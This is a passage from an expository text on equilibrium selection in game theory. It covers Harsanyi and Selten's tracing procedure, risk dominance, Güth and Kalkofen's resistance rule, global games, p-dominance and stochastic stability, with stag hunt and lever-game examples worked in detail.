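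The tracing procedure leads to Stag from 1/6 of the square of all possible priors and to Hare from the other 5/6. The policy-gradient learners described earlier reached Stag from 2/9 of the square, so the two processes mostly agree. They disagree at 0.5 and 0.9, for example, where the learners end up hunting stag and the tracing procedure ends at Hare.

### When the path branches

If *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 is exactly 1, both hunters reach their threshold at the same moment. With priors of 0.5 about player 1 and 1 about player 2, player 1's belief falls as 1 − *t* and player 2's rises as 0.5 + 0.5*t*, and both equal 2/3 at *t* = 1/3. If player 1 switches there, the path leads to joint Hare. If player 2 switches, it leads to joint Stag. If both mix, it leads to the mixed equilibrium. The starting point is therefore connected to all three equilibria of the stag hunt, and the linear procedure doesn't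 select one.

Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, calls the procedure feasible if at least one path runs from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1, and well-defined if exactly one does. The procedure is always feasible, but for some games and priors it is not well-defined.

Harsanyi's remedy was the logarithmic tracing procedure. It adds a small term to each player's payoff, proportional to the sum of the logarithms of that player's action probabilities. The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches 0, so every player gives every action a positive probability. The size of the term depends on a small number ε and shrinks as *t* rises. At *t* = 0 the modified game has exactly one equilibrium. The procedure follows the path from there to *t* = 1, repeats this for smaller and smaller ε, and takes the limit of the end points.

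Harsanyi in 1975, and Harsanyi and Selten in their book, claimed that this construction always works. In 1991 Schanuel, Simon and Zame found two gaps in the argument. For a given ε, the continuation of the starting point might not be a single curve, and the end points had not been shown to approach a limit as ε shrank. They closed both gaps by writing the equilibrium conditions for the modified games as polynomial equations. The geometry of sets defined by such equations implies that the construction fails for at most a finite number of values of ε, and that the end points converge when those values are left out.

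The logarithmic procedure assigns exactly one equilibrium to every prior. The linear procedure is well-defined for almost all priors, and whenever it is, it selects the same equilibrium. In practice, one can use the linear procedure and turn to the logarithmic one only when the linear one leaves a tie. Liu notes that Herings later proved the feasibility of the linear procedure from standard fixed-point theorems, without logarithms.

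### Choosing the prior

The traces above started from arbitrary priors. To compare two particular equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten derive the prior from the equilibria themselves. It is known as the bicentric prior, and van Damme and Carlsson describe it as the forecast of an outside observer who makes three assumptions:

- Each player believes that the others will all play their part in one equilibrium, with probability *z*, or all play their part in the other, with probability 1 − *z*.
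- Each player chooses a best reply to that belief.
- The observer doesn't know any player's *z*, treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and treats different players' values as independent.

In the stag hunt, let *z* be a hunter's probability that the solution is joint Stag. The hunter chooses Stag if *z* is above 2/3, which happens with probability 1/3, so the prior is that each hunter plays Stag with probability 1/3. Against this prior, Stag averages 4/3 and Hare averages 7/3, so both hunters plan Hare at *t* = 0 and never switch. Joint Hare therefore risk-dominates joint Stag, which agrees with the result from comparing products of deviation losses.

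The same agreement holds in every 2×2 game with two strict equilibria. If the players' thresholds for choosing Stag are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the prior gives them probabilities 1 − *r*₁ and 1 − *r*₂ of doing so. Player 1 chooses Stag if 1 − *r*₂ is above *r*₁, and player 2 does if 1 − *r*₁ is above *r*₂. Both conditions hold exactly when *r*₁ + *r*₂ < 1, so the players' choices at *t* = 0 already form an equilibrium, which the tracing procedure leaves unchanged.

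When the thresholds add up to exactly 1, both players are indifferent at the start, and the logarithmic version determines the outcome. This happens in the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 5 and 1. The prior sends each person to their own favourite place with probability 5/6, which is already the mixed equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the single logarithmic path also ends there. The trace therefore reaches neither of the two pure equilibria being compared, so under Harsanyi and Selten's definition neither risk-dominates the other.

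Tracing matters more in larger games, where the players' best replies to the prior may not form an equilibrium. In some of these games, though, adding up the players' thresholds gives the same ranking as tracing. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, uses Harsanyi and Selten's theorem to this effect for two-player games in which no third action is ever a best reply to a mixture of the two equilibria being compared.

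### Güth's objection to correlated beliefs

With three or more players, the observer's first assumption becomes questionable. Under that assumption, each player believes that the others will all follow the same equilibrium, and so expects their choices to be perfectly correlated, even though they choose independently. The economist Werner Güth objected in 1985 that such beliefs may reflect the strategic situation poorly, and gave an example in which they lead to a counterintuitive result. He proposed that each player instead have a separate belief about each opponent, drawn independently and uniformly.

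A stag hunt with three players shows the difference. Stag pays 1 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise, and Hare always pays *x*, which is between 0 and 1. Under Harsanyi and Selten's assumption, a player chooses Stag if *z* is above *x*, so the prior probability of Stag is 1 − *x*. Stag then pays off with probability (1 − *x*)², since both other players must choose it. If *x* is 0.3, Stag's expected payoff is 0.49, which is more than Hare pays, so all three players choose Stag.

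Under Güth's proposal, a player chooses Stag only if the product of two independent beliefs is above *x*. For *x* = 0.3, this happens with probability about 0.34. The chance that both other players choose Stag is then about 0.11, which is below *x*, so all three players choose Hare.

Güth later proposed two other rules. The first, from 1990, takes any two players and has each assume that everyone else will act as the other one does, which reduces the game to a two-player stag hunt. The second, developed with Kalkofen in 1989, compares how much players at each equilibrium can doubt the others before they would do better to deviate. In this game it selects joint Stag if Stag is the better choice for a player who expects each of the others to pick at random. The table shows how high the safe payoff *x* can be in the three-player game before each rule switches from Stag to Hare.

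| Rule | Highest *x* for Stag |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.38 |
| Risk dominance with Güth's independent beliefs | 0.21 |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance rule | 0.25 |
| Güth's two-player reduction | 0.50 |

With two players, all four rules give 0.50. Van Damme and Carlsson trace disagreements among the rules to their assumptions about correlation between the other players' beliefs or strategies. They find risk dominance more intuitive than the two-player reduction, which gives the same answer regardless of the number of hunters. Güth himself acknowledged that this insensitivity to the number of players might be a serious defect.

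### Risk dominance can run in a circle

Van Damme gives an example of the cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce in larger games. Two players each choose among four actions in a symmetric game, and the table shows a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Partner plays D | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
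| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Harsanyi and Selten solve a game by assuming that each player has a tiny probability of choosing any given action by mistake. D is then always worse than A, so nobody chooses it deliberately. The chance of a mistaken D makes A slightly better than B when the partner intends to play A, and the chance of a mistaken A makes B slightly better than C when the partner intends to play B. Joint A, joint B and joint C are therefore all strict equilibria.

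A player loses almost nothing by leaving joint A for B but loses 2 by leaving joint B for A, so B risk-dominates A. A player loses almost nothing by leaving joint B for C but loses 1 by leaving joint C for B, so C risk-dominates B. However, a player loses 3 by leaving joint A for C and only 1 by leaving joint C for A, so A risk-dominates C.

Payoff dominance would select A in this game, since A gives both players their highest payoff. If only risk dominance is used, Harsanyi and Selten resolve the cycle by supposing that each player expects A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. B then averages 5/3, while A and C each average 1, so B is selected. Van Damme objects that this ignores how strong each comparison is. C beats B and B beats A overwhelmingly, while A beats C by a much smaller margin, so players might reasonably expect C. C is also the only action left after repeatedly eliminating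 any action that another matches or beats whatever the partner chooses. Güth and Kalkofen's rule takes strength into account, and it selects A.

### Does tracing describe reasoning?

Harsanyi (1976), in *A solution concept for n-person noncooperative games*, presented the procedure as a mathematical representation of how rational players bring their plans and expectations into line. In the subtitle of his 1987 article *The tracing procedure*, he described it as "a self-correcting reasoning procedure". In the stag hunt traces, each hunter can be read as starting with a guess, noticing what the other would do in response to a similar guess, and giving that response more and more weight.

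The procedure assumes that both hunters gain confidence at the same rate, which is hard to justify. In the trace that started from 0.6 and 0.9, player 2 switched at *t* ≈ 0.17, before player 1 could switch at 0.26. If player 1's confidence in the current plans grew twice as fast as player 2's, player 1 would reach 0.26 when player 2 was only at 0.13. Player 1 would then switch first, and the hunters would end up with the hare. Two people thinking separately have no reason to gain confidence at the same rate, and they receive no new information that would explain why their confidence rises at all.

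The equilibrium reached can depend on the path as well as the pace. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study a relative of the logarithmic procedure that starts from uniformly random play and gradually increases the weight on payoffs from zero. They apply it to games in which players earn something only if they all choose the same action. With two players, the path ends at the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the two players' payoffs, if that action is unique.

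Suppose that both choosing A gives the players 16 and 1, and both choosing B gives them 5 each. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so Dong and Zhang's path ends at A. The linear procedure, started from the same even beliefs, ends at B. Player 1 initially plans A and player 2 plans B, but player 1 switches to B at *t* ≈ 0.52, before player 2 would switch to A at *t* ≈ 0.67. B is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, since its product of deviation losses is 25, compared with 16 for A. Both paths are smooth, so the idea of gradual adjustment gives no reason to favour one over the other.

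The prior is open to a similar challenge, because it determines which equilibrium tracing selects. Liu proves that every equilibrium is the trace of at least one prior, namely the equilibrium itself, so tracing can lead to any equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson object that the Harsanyi–Selten approach rests on "more or less ad hoc thought processes", because it assumes a uniform distribution of beliefs instead of deriving it from what the players know. Liu objects that players may not be confident enough to hold one precise prior, let alone the same one. He proposes starting from a set of priors and asking how well each equilibrium holds up across them.

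These objections matter much less if tracing is only a definition that assigns one equilibrium to each prior. Tracing can also be used to compute equilibria. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) uses it this way and extends both versions to games played in several stages. But a definition gives a hunter no reason to expect the partner to use it. Players can rely on the result only if they already share the prior and the rule for revising it.

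## How does the full theory pick one equilibrium in any finite game?

Payoff dominance and risk dominance compare two equilibria, and tracing needs a starting prior. To solve every finite game, Harsanyi and Selten also had to settle which equilibria to compare, in what order, and what to do when the comparisons end in a tie. Their procedure breaks a game into smaller ones, solves those and combines the answers. In his foreword to their book, Robert Aumann compared the theory to the first heavier-than-air flying machine because its main implication was "that it can be done" (quoted in Mitzkewitz, 2017, *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games*).

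### Agents and small mistakes

The procedure starts from the standard form of a game, in which a separate agent makes each of a player's decisions. All of a player's agents share that player's payoffs. In the stag hunt, each hunter makes one decision and so has one agent.

In a game from Van Damme's 1990 paper, player 1 has two agents. The first agent chooses whether to stop, which gives both players 2, or to continue. If it continues, the second agent and player 2 simultaneously choose X or Y. If both choose X, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Y, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 4. If the choices differ, both players get 0.

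The procedure then adds mistakes. Every agent takes each available action with at least a tiny probability ε, the same for all agents and actions. The theory solves this perturbed game and takes the limit of the solutions as ε shrinks to zero. Because of the mistakes, every decision in the game has some chance of being reached, so no agent can plan a foolish move on the assumption that it will never have to make it. The book doesn't show that the limit always exists. According to van Damme, it refers readers to an unpublished 1977 paper in which Harsanyi and Selten suggested that there should be no difficulties.

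### Solving cells first

A cell is a group of agents whose best choices depend only on what the others in the group do. In van Damme's game, the two agents who choose between X and Y form a cell. Player 1's first decision affects how likely their choices are to matter, but not which choice is better. The mistakes are needed here too, because without them the second stage could have zero probability, and the two agents would then have no reason to prefer either choice.

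The procedure solves the smallest cells first, fixes their agents' choices at that solution, and then solves the rest of the game. In the cell here, both agents choosing X and both choosing Y are equilibria, and neither payoff-dominates the other. The product of the deviation losses is 3 × 1 = 3 for X and 1 × 4 = 4 for Y, so both agents choose Y. Player 1 would therefore get 1 by continuing, so player 1 stops and gets 2.

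The answer changes if player 1 chooses a complete plan at the outset instead of acting through agents. The procedure drops the plan to continue and play Y, which can never give player 1 more than 1, and merges the two plans that begin with stopping, because they have identical consequences. Player 1 is left with stopping or continuing with X. When player 1 intends to stop, player 2's choice matters only after a mistake, so player 2 loses only 3ε by choosing X instead of Y. The product for stopping is therefore 2 × 3ε, which is close to zero, while the product for continuing with X is 1 × 1. Player 1 now continues and gets 3. Harsanyi and Selten prefer the answer with agents because they want a later stage of a game to have the same solution as it would have on its own.

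### Removing and merging actions

Within each cell, the procedure removes inferior actions. An action is inferior if some other action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others too. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt could also toss a coin to decide between Stag and Hare. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 2/3, the coin toss does as well as either action, but against any other partner Stag or Hare does better. Stag is a best reply at 2/3 and everywhere above it, so the coin toss is inferior. An action is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. Every weakly dominated action is inferior, but the coin toss is inferior without being weakly dominated.

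Next, if an agent is indifferent between several actions whatever the others do, the procedure replaces those actions with a random choice that gives each the same probability, even if other players care which one the agent takes. For example, if a guide earns the same fee for leading the hunters to the forest or the plain, the procedure treats the guide as choosing each half the time. Removing and merging actions can create new cells, which the procedure goes back and solves first.

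### Formations and the first candidates

Once nothing more can be removed, the procedure looks for formations. A formation gives each agent a set of actions that includes all its best replies whenever it expects the others to play only actions in their own sets. A formation is primitive if it contains no smaller formation. Every strict equilibrium is a primitive formation, because an agent that expects the others to play it has only one best reply.

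Larger primitive formations are useful in games that have no strict equilibria, or that have other stable patterns besides them. Suppose two players can each stay at home or come out and show heads or tails. If both come out, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1 when the coins match, and these payoffs are swapped when they differ. If both stay at home, each gets 1, and if only one comes out, neither gets anything. Staying at home is a strict equilibrium. Heads and tails together form a second primitive formation, because a player who expects the other to come out always does better by coming out too.

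Each primitive formation supplies one candidate for the solution. If the formation is a single strict equilibrium, that equilibrium is the candidate. Otherwise the procedure traces from the centroid, the prior that gives equal probability to each action in the formation. In the coin game, this produces an even mix of heads and tails, which gives each player a payoff of 2. This mixed equilibrium payoff-dominates staying at home, so it becomes the solution.

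The stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, by contrast, never becomes a candidate. Van Damme explains that Harsanyi and Selten distrusted such equilibria because a player whose beliefs are even slightly off will switch from the mixture to one of the pure actions. In the stag hunt, this switch leads towards one of the strict equilibria, whereas in the coin game small errors of belief still leave both players choosing heads or tails.

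### Comparing candidates and breaking ties

The procedure compares the candidates in pairs, by payoff dominance where it applies and by risk dominance where it doesn't. It keeps the candidates that the others dominate least, compares those again, and repeats this until no more drop out. In the stag hunt, the two candidates are joint Stag and joint Hare, and the first comparison selects joint Stag because it payoff-dominates joint Hare.

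If several candidates survive, the procedure averages them, uses the average as a prior and traces it to a single equilibrium, which replaces the tied candidates. The candidates eliminated in the last round before the tie then return, and the comparisons resume.

In the battle of the sexes, the two equilibria in which the players meet are tied. In their average, each player chooses each place half the time, and the tracing procedure leads from that average to the mixed equilibrium. Each player would get a higher payoff from either meeting, but the theory has already removed those two equilibria from the candidates, so it selects the mixed one.

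### Ten levers from start to finish

Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If both pull the same lever, each gets 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, both get nothing.

1. Each player has one agent. Small mistakes alter the payoffs slightly, but too little to affect any comparison below.
2. Each player's best lever depends on the other's choice, so the game doesn't split into cells.
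3. Every lever is the only best reply to a partner who is sure to pull it, so no lever is inferior and none can merge.
4. Both players pulling the same lever is a strict equilibrium for each of the ten levers. These ten equilibria are the primitive formations and the first candidates.
5. Each of the nine levers payoff-dominates the tenth, since 1 is more than 0.9. The tenth drops out.
6. The nine have equal payoffs and equal deviation losses, so they tie. Their average is a random choice with probability 1/9 on each. Each of the nine levers then pays 1/9 on average and the tenth pays nothing, so the random choice is already an equilibrium. The logarithmic procedure treats the nine alike and ends there.
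7. The random choice replaces the nine, and the tenth lever returns. It pays 0.9 against 1/9, so it payoff-dominates the random choice.

The solution is for both players to pull the 0.9 lever, which they can coordinate on because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. This result depends on the rule that brings back eliminated candidates. Without that rule, the tenth lever would be discarded for good at step 5, and the players would match only one time in nine. If the tenth lever paid less than 1/9, the solution would be the random choice among the other nine.

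The same respect for symmetry can prevent coordination when players could learn from each other. Suppose there are only two levers, each paying 1, and the players pull twice, seeing the first result before the second pull. If they choose at random in the first round, then repeat their choices after a match and choose at random again after a mismatch, their expected total is 1.25. But the second round on its own looks like a single-round game, so Harsanyi and Selten's solution has them choose at random in both rounds, for an expected total of 1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a lever game with more than one round. It explains that converting the game to standard form adds symmetries that hide the structure the players could have used.

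Most games take longer to solve than the levers game. Mitzkewitz takes about thirty pages to solve a class of games in which a sender of one of two types either ends the game or sends a signal, and a receiver then picks one of two replies. Code written for *General Social Agents* (2025) automates a simplified version of the theory for symmetric two-player games. It lists the game's Nash equilibria, discards groups that contain no symmetric equilibrium, and ranks the rest by an index of risk. When it needs the tracing procedure, it starts from uniform play in the whole game.

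### Bargaining and markets

Harsanyi and Selten apply the theory to several kinds of bargaining and trade. The simplest are unanimity games, in which the players get nothing unless they all choose the same alternative. As in the earlier example of dividing 10 units, a player who deviates alone loses their whole payoff, so the solution is the alternative with the largest product of payoffs. If two people can agree on payoffs of 8 and 1, 4 and 3, or 2 and 5, the products are 8, 12 and 10, and the solution is 4 and 3. This is Nash's bargaining result. This rule requires a single alternative with the largest product, which the lever game lacks.

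An outside option changes the result only if it is good enough. When two people divide a dollar and one of them can take α instead, that person receives the larger of √α and 1/2. An option worth 0.20 makes no difference, since its square root is below 1/2, but an option worth 0.36 raises the share to 0.60. When one seller faces identical buyers who value the object at 1, the price is 1/2 with one buyer and 3/5 with two.

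Selten and Güth applied the theory to firms deciding whether to enter a market. Suppose three firms have entry costs of 1, 2 and 2.5, and each entrant earns 3 before entry costs if two enter but only 0.5 if all three do. Entry by any two of the firms is an equilibrium. The theory selects the one in which the two firms with the lowest costs enter, which is also the efficient choice. But its solution can be inefficient when bargainers have private information about what they would get without a deal, because they may fail to reach an agreement that would have benefited both.

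### Duplicates, dominated actions and jumps

Listing the same action twice can change the solution, even though the players' real options stay the same. The procedure merges duplicates only after it has added the mistakes, so a duplicated action still receives two shares of them. In van Damme's example, player 1 moves left or right only by mistake, and player 2's best reply depends on which mistake is more likely. Player 2 answers with right if left is listed twice, and with left if right is listed twice.

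Mistakes can also keep actions in the game that repeated elimination would remove. The table shows a player's own payoff in a symmetric game from van Damme's 1990 paper.

| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Eliminating weakly dominated strategies removes A first, because B never does worse than A and sometimes does better. Without A, C never does worse than B and sometimes does better, so this removes B too and only C remains. In the perturbed game, however, a partner who intends B still plays A and C with probability ε each. Against this partner, B earns 3ε from the mistaken A's, while C earns only ε from the mistaken C's. Joint B is therefore a strict equilibrium, and the theory selects it because its payoff is 2, compared with 1 for joint C.

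Van Damme's handbook chapter concludes from such cases that the theory can select dominated strategies. The 1990 examples support only a narrower claim, because B is dominated only after A has been removed, and the theory's solution always survives the first round of elimination. Stopping there can also be defended. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg showed that if players have slight doubts about one another's payoffs, rational players can justify only one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, followed by rounds that remove strategies that are always worse. Harsanyi and Selten's solution survives this procedure.

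The solution can also jump when payoffs change slightly. If the tenth lever pays 0.99, the players earn 0.99. If it pays exactly 1, all ten levers tie, and a random choice earns them 1/10 on average. If it pays 1.01, they earn 1.01. This jump is easy to explain, because any theory that obeys the symmetry postulate must give 1/10 when the levers are identical.

Other jumps have less obvious causes. In a model of job-market signalling that van Damme and Güth solved, workers of high and low productivity choose the same education as long as unproductive workers are rare. Above a certain share of unproductive workers, the equilibrium in which the two types choose different levels of education becomes a primitive formation, so it enters the comparison and wins by risk dominance. Güth and Selten found jumps in the price of an artwork that might be a forgery, and admitted that they had no plausible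 intuitive explanation for them.

### Güth and Kalkofen's rival theory

Güth and Kalkofen's 1989 monograph *Unique solutions for strategic games* keeps the division into cells but compares equilibria differently. It measures a player's resistance, meaning how likely the others can be to switch to a rival equilibrium before the player would do better to switch too. In the stag hunt, a hunter's resistance is 1/3 at joint Stag and 2/3 at joint Hare. Dividing the second by the first gives 2 for each hunter, and multiplying across the two hunters gives joint Hare a resistance of 4 against joint Stag. Joint Stag's resistance against joint Hare is the inverse, 1/4. The rule finds the strongest resistance against each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium for which it is lowest, here joint Hare.

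With more than two equilibria, this rule always produces a ranking, whereas risk dominance can cycle. In the cyclic game with actions D, A, B and C, the strongest resistance against joint C is 9, from joint A. The strongest resistances against joint A and joint B grow without limit as mistakes become rarer. The definition therefore selects C, the action that repeated elimination leaves, although van Damme's paper names A. But if B's payoff against B falls from 2 to 1, joint B is no longer an equilibrium, and risk dominance and resistance both select A, while elimination still leaves C.

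Güth and Kalkofen also drop the preference for primitive formations. Instead, they add a logarithmic term to the payoffs, which they expected to leave only a finite number of equilibria, all strict. Van Damme notes that this was an unproven conjecture. He also considers the theory incomplete because the players' individual resistances can be combined in several ways, and the solution can depend on which one is used.

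### A theorem against any selection

A 1996 result about consistency affects both theories and any other that selects among Nash equilibria. A theory is consistent if, whenever some players commit to the strategies it recommends, its recommendations to the other players are still a solution of the smaller game they face.

*Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* (Norde, Potters and colleagues, 1996) proves that no theory can select among equilibria if it satisfies consistency and two modest conditions: every game has a solution, and a person playing alone may choose any action with the highest payoff. For any equilibrium of any game, the proof adds players to build a larger game with only one equilibrium, in which the original players play their parts of the original equilibrium. The theory has to accept the larger game's equilibrium because every game must have a solution. Once the extra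 players commit to their parts, consistency requires the theory to accept the original equilibrium too.

In the stag hunt, one larger game leads to joint Stag and another to joint Hare. Once the extra players have committed, the two hunters face the same payoffs in both cases, so a consistent theory must accept both outcomes. By the same argument, it must also accept the mixed equilibrium.

Harsanyi and Selten avoid the theorem by requiring consistency only for cells. The hunters in these larger games needn't form a cell, because the extra players' choices can affect which action is better for them. Whether this limit is reasonable depends on what commitment means. If the extra players are committed, the hunters face an ordinary stag hunt, and endogenous expectations requires that its solution not depend on how the game arose. But the hunters may remember the larger game, in which only one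 outcome was possible. Full consistency makes the solution depend on that history, which Harsanyi and Selten's postulates rule out.

In *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions*, Dufwenberg, Norde and colleagues instead apply consistency to theories that recommend a set of strategies to each player rather than a single combination. They show that such theories have desirable properties that theories recommending particular combinations lack. However, these theories do not guarantee uniqueness, which was Harsanyi and Selten's first requirement for a solution.

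## Does noise in payoffs or in learning select the risk-dominant equilibrium?

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from postulates about how uncertain players form beliefs. In the early 1990s, game theorists found two ways to reach it without those postulates. One assumes that players observe the payoffs with a small error, and then only eliminates dominated actions. The other drops the assumption that players are rational and follows a population that adapts to past play and occasionally makes mistakes. Both lead to the hare equilibrium in the stag hunt, but in both cases the result depends on the kind of noise.

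### Payoffs observed with a small error

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities and each player observes the draw with some error. Van Damme illustrates this with a stag hunt in which the value of hunting hare, *x*, can vary.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, *x* + 1 |
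| Hare | *x* + 1, 0 | *x*, *x* |

Setting *x* to 2 gives the original game. Whatever the partner does, Stag is better if *x* is below 0 and Hare is better if *x* is above 3. Between 0 and 3, joint Stag and joint Hare are both strict equilibria.

The hunters initially consider every value of *x* from −1 to 4 equally likely. Each then observes *x* plus an error of their own, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. Suppose ε is 0.1. A hunter who observes 2 knows that *x* lies between 1.9 and 2.1 but doesn't know exactly what the partner observed.

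If the partner hunts stag with probability *a*, Stag averages 4*a* and Hare averages *a* + *x*, so Hare is better when *a* is below *x*/3. A hunter doesn't know *x* exactly but can use the observation, which is the best estimate of *x*, in its place.

A hunter who observes more than 3 chooses Hare whatever the partner does. A hunter who observes exactly 3 knows that the partner is equally likely to have observed more or less than 3, so the partner chooses Hare with probability at least 1/2. Hare is then better by at least 1.5. Because this margin is large, hunters who observe slightly less than 3 should choose Hare too. With ε at 0.1, this holds for observations down to about 2.86.

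Both hunters can work this out, so repeating the argument from 2.86 lowers the boundary to 2.74, then 2.64, and so on in shrinking steps. After about fourteen rounds the boundary falls below 2, so a hunter who observes the original payoff also chooses Hare. The process stops at 3/2 because a hunter at the boundary may still expect the partner to hunt stag with probability 1/2, and Hare is the better reply to that belief only if *x*/3 is above 1/2.

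The argument also works upwards from 0. Hunters who observe less than 0 choose Stag, so a hunter at the boundary expects the partner to choose Stag with probability at least 1/2. Stag is the better reply to that belief as long as *x* is below 3/2. Iterated dominance therefore determines the choice at every observation except 3/2.

Risk dominance also switches at this point, because a hunter's loss from deviating is 3 − *x* at joint Stag and *x* at joint Hare, and these are equal when *x* is 3/2. Each hunter therefore plays the risk-dominant equilibrium of the game they observe. Harsanyi and Selten built even odds into their prior, but here the even odds come from the observation errors, because a hunter at the boundary considers the partner's observation equally likely to be higher or lower.

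Making the errors smaller changes the number of rounds but not the boundary. Van Damme and Carlsson also proved that in 2×2 games the result holds for a wide class of prior beliefs and error distributions, regardless of which payoffs are uncertain. But the players must consider it possible for either action to be dominant. If hunters were sure from the start that *x* lay between 1 and 2.5, neither argument could begin. If the errors disappear completely, all three equilibria of the stag hunt return.

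### What small errors do to common knowledge

Tiny errors can have such a large effect because they destroy common knowledge of the payoffs. A hunter who observes 2 is certain that Hare is not dominant and that the partner knows this too. But the partner may have observed as much as 2.2, and would then consider it possible that the hunter observed 2.4. After six such steps, the chain reaches observations above 3, where Hare is dominant, so hunters who reason about what the partner thinks they think cannot ignore those cases.

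This demands a lot of reasoning from hunters. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau, whose story gave the game its name, assumed much less of it. His hunters chase any hare that comes within reach, without worrying that their companions will lose the stag.

That story suggests a different kind of noise. Suppose that *x* is known to be 2, but each hunter has an independent 1% chance of finding a hare so good that they take it whatever the partner does. If hunters who find no such hare hunt stag, each of them expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 99%, far above the threshold of 2/3. Joint Stag therefore remains an equilibrium. Joint Hare does too.

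In 1973, Harsanyi studied independent disturbances of this kind and found that they can justify nearly every equilibrium. The errors in a global game have a different effect because both observations concern the same *x*. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of noise depends on the situation being modelled.

### p-dominance

Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem covers only 2×2 games. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced two concepts, one for the payoffs and one for the players' information, to explain the theorem's logic and extend it to games with more actions.

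An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever they believe with probability at least *p* that all the others will play their equilibrium actions. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, and a lower *p* means that players need less confidence in each other to stay with the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, joint Stag is 2/3-dominant and joint Hare is 1/3-dominant. In symmetric 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is *p*-dominant for some *p* below 1/2.

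The information concept, belief potential, measures how easily doubts spread from one possible observation to the next. In the noisy stag hunt, a hunter whose observation lies just outside some range believes with probability close to 1/2 that the partner's lies inside it. Shin and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is the unique outcome if its *p* is below the belief potential. Joint Hare meets this condition because its *p* of 1/3 is below 1/2, but joint Stag does not.

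With more actions, there may be no equilibrium that passes. In van Damme's four-action game, where risk dominance is cyclic, both players choosing C is the only strict equilibrium before Harsanyi and Selten add a small probability of mistakes. It is only 4/5-dominant, because a player who believes the partner will choose D with probability above 1/5 does better with A.

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs*, study which equilibria survive every small departure from common knowledge of the payoffs. Even a strict equilibrium may not survive. Their example, a variation on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, has the same deviation losses as the stag hunt (1 and 2), so the argument also applies to the stag hunt.

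Suppose there is a tiny probability ε that hunter 1 always hunts hare. Otherwise, hunter 1's computer sends hunter 2 a message saying so. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, and each message gets lost with probability ε.

If hunter 2 receives nothing, either hunter 1 always hunts hare, which has probability ε, or the first message got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first explanation is slightly more likely, so hunter 2 believes with probability above 1/2 that hunter 1 will hunt hare, and any probability above 1/3 makes Hare the better choice. If hunter 1 sent a message but received no confirmation, the most likely explanation is that hunter 2 received nothing and will hunt hare, so hunter 1 should do the same. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so both hunters choose Hare even after a thousand messages, when each is sure that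 the other has ordinary payoffs.

Kajii and Morris report that a generalisation of risk dominance to more players and actions is enough to make an equilibrium robust in this sense, but many games have no robust equilibrium. They also describe a condition, due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, under which every strict equilibrium survives. With probability close to one, the ordinary payoffs must be close to common knowledge, meaning that everyone is nearly sure of them, nearly sure that everyone else is nearly sure, and so on. The case against joint Stag therefore depends on long chains of doubt, which a public announcement heard by both hunters would prevent.

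### Counting mistakes in a population

The second route starts from Nash's "mass action" interpretation, in which players learn from repeated play. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Peyton Young (1993) added a small rate of random mistakes to this process.

*Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Yildiz, describes the general method. The modeller describes the possible states of the population, specifies how players adjust, adds a small probability of mistakes, and examines where the population spends its time as that probability goes to zero.

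Suppose 100 hunters repeatedly play the stag hunt against one another. In each period, every hunter chooses the best reply to the mix of choices in the previous period. If at least 67 hunted stag, everyone now hunts stag; otherwise, everyone hunts hare. Without mistakes, the population then repeats that choice forever, so its starting point determines whether it hunts stag or hare.

Now suppose each hunter makes the wrong choice with a small probability ε. The population can then move from any state to any other, so the long-run share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on where it started. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share stays positive as ε goes to zero.

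The population needs 34 mistakes in the same period to leave joint Stag, which reduce the number of stag hunters to 66, and 67 mistakes to leave joint Hare. When ε is small, the probabilities of these events are roughly proportional to ε³⁴ and ε⁶⁷, so leaving Hare is far less likely than leaving Stag. As ε goes to zero, the share of time the population spends at joint Hare goes to one. In larger populations, about a third of the hunters must err to leave Stag and about two thirds to leave Hare. In any symmetric 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, the process selects the risk-dominant one because it has the larger basin of attraction.

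Counting mistakes also selects an equilibrium in the game where risk dominance is cyclic. Against a population that plays A, B does as well as A, and a single mistaken B makes B strictly better. In a population that plays B, a single mistaken C likewise makes C strictly better. Leaving C takes mistakes by about a fifth of the population. With many players, C is therefore the stochastically stable choice, and Güth and Kalkofen's resistance rule also selects it.

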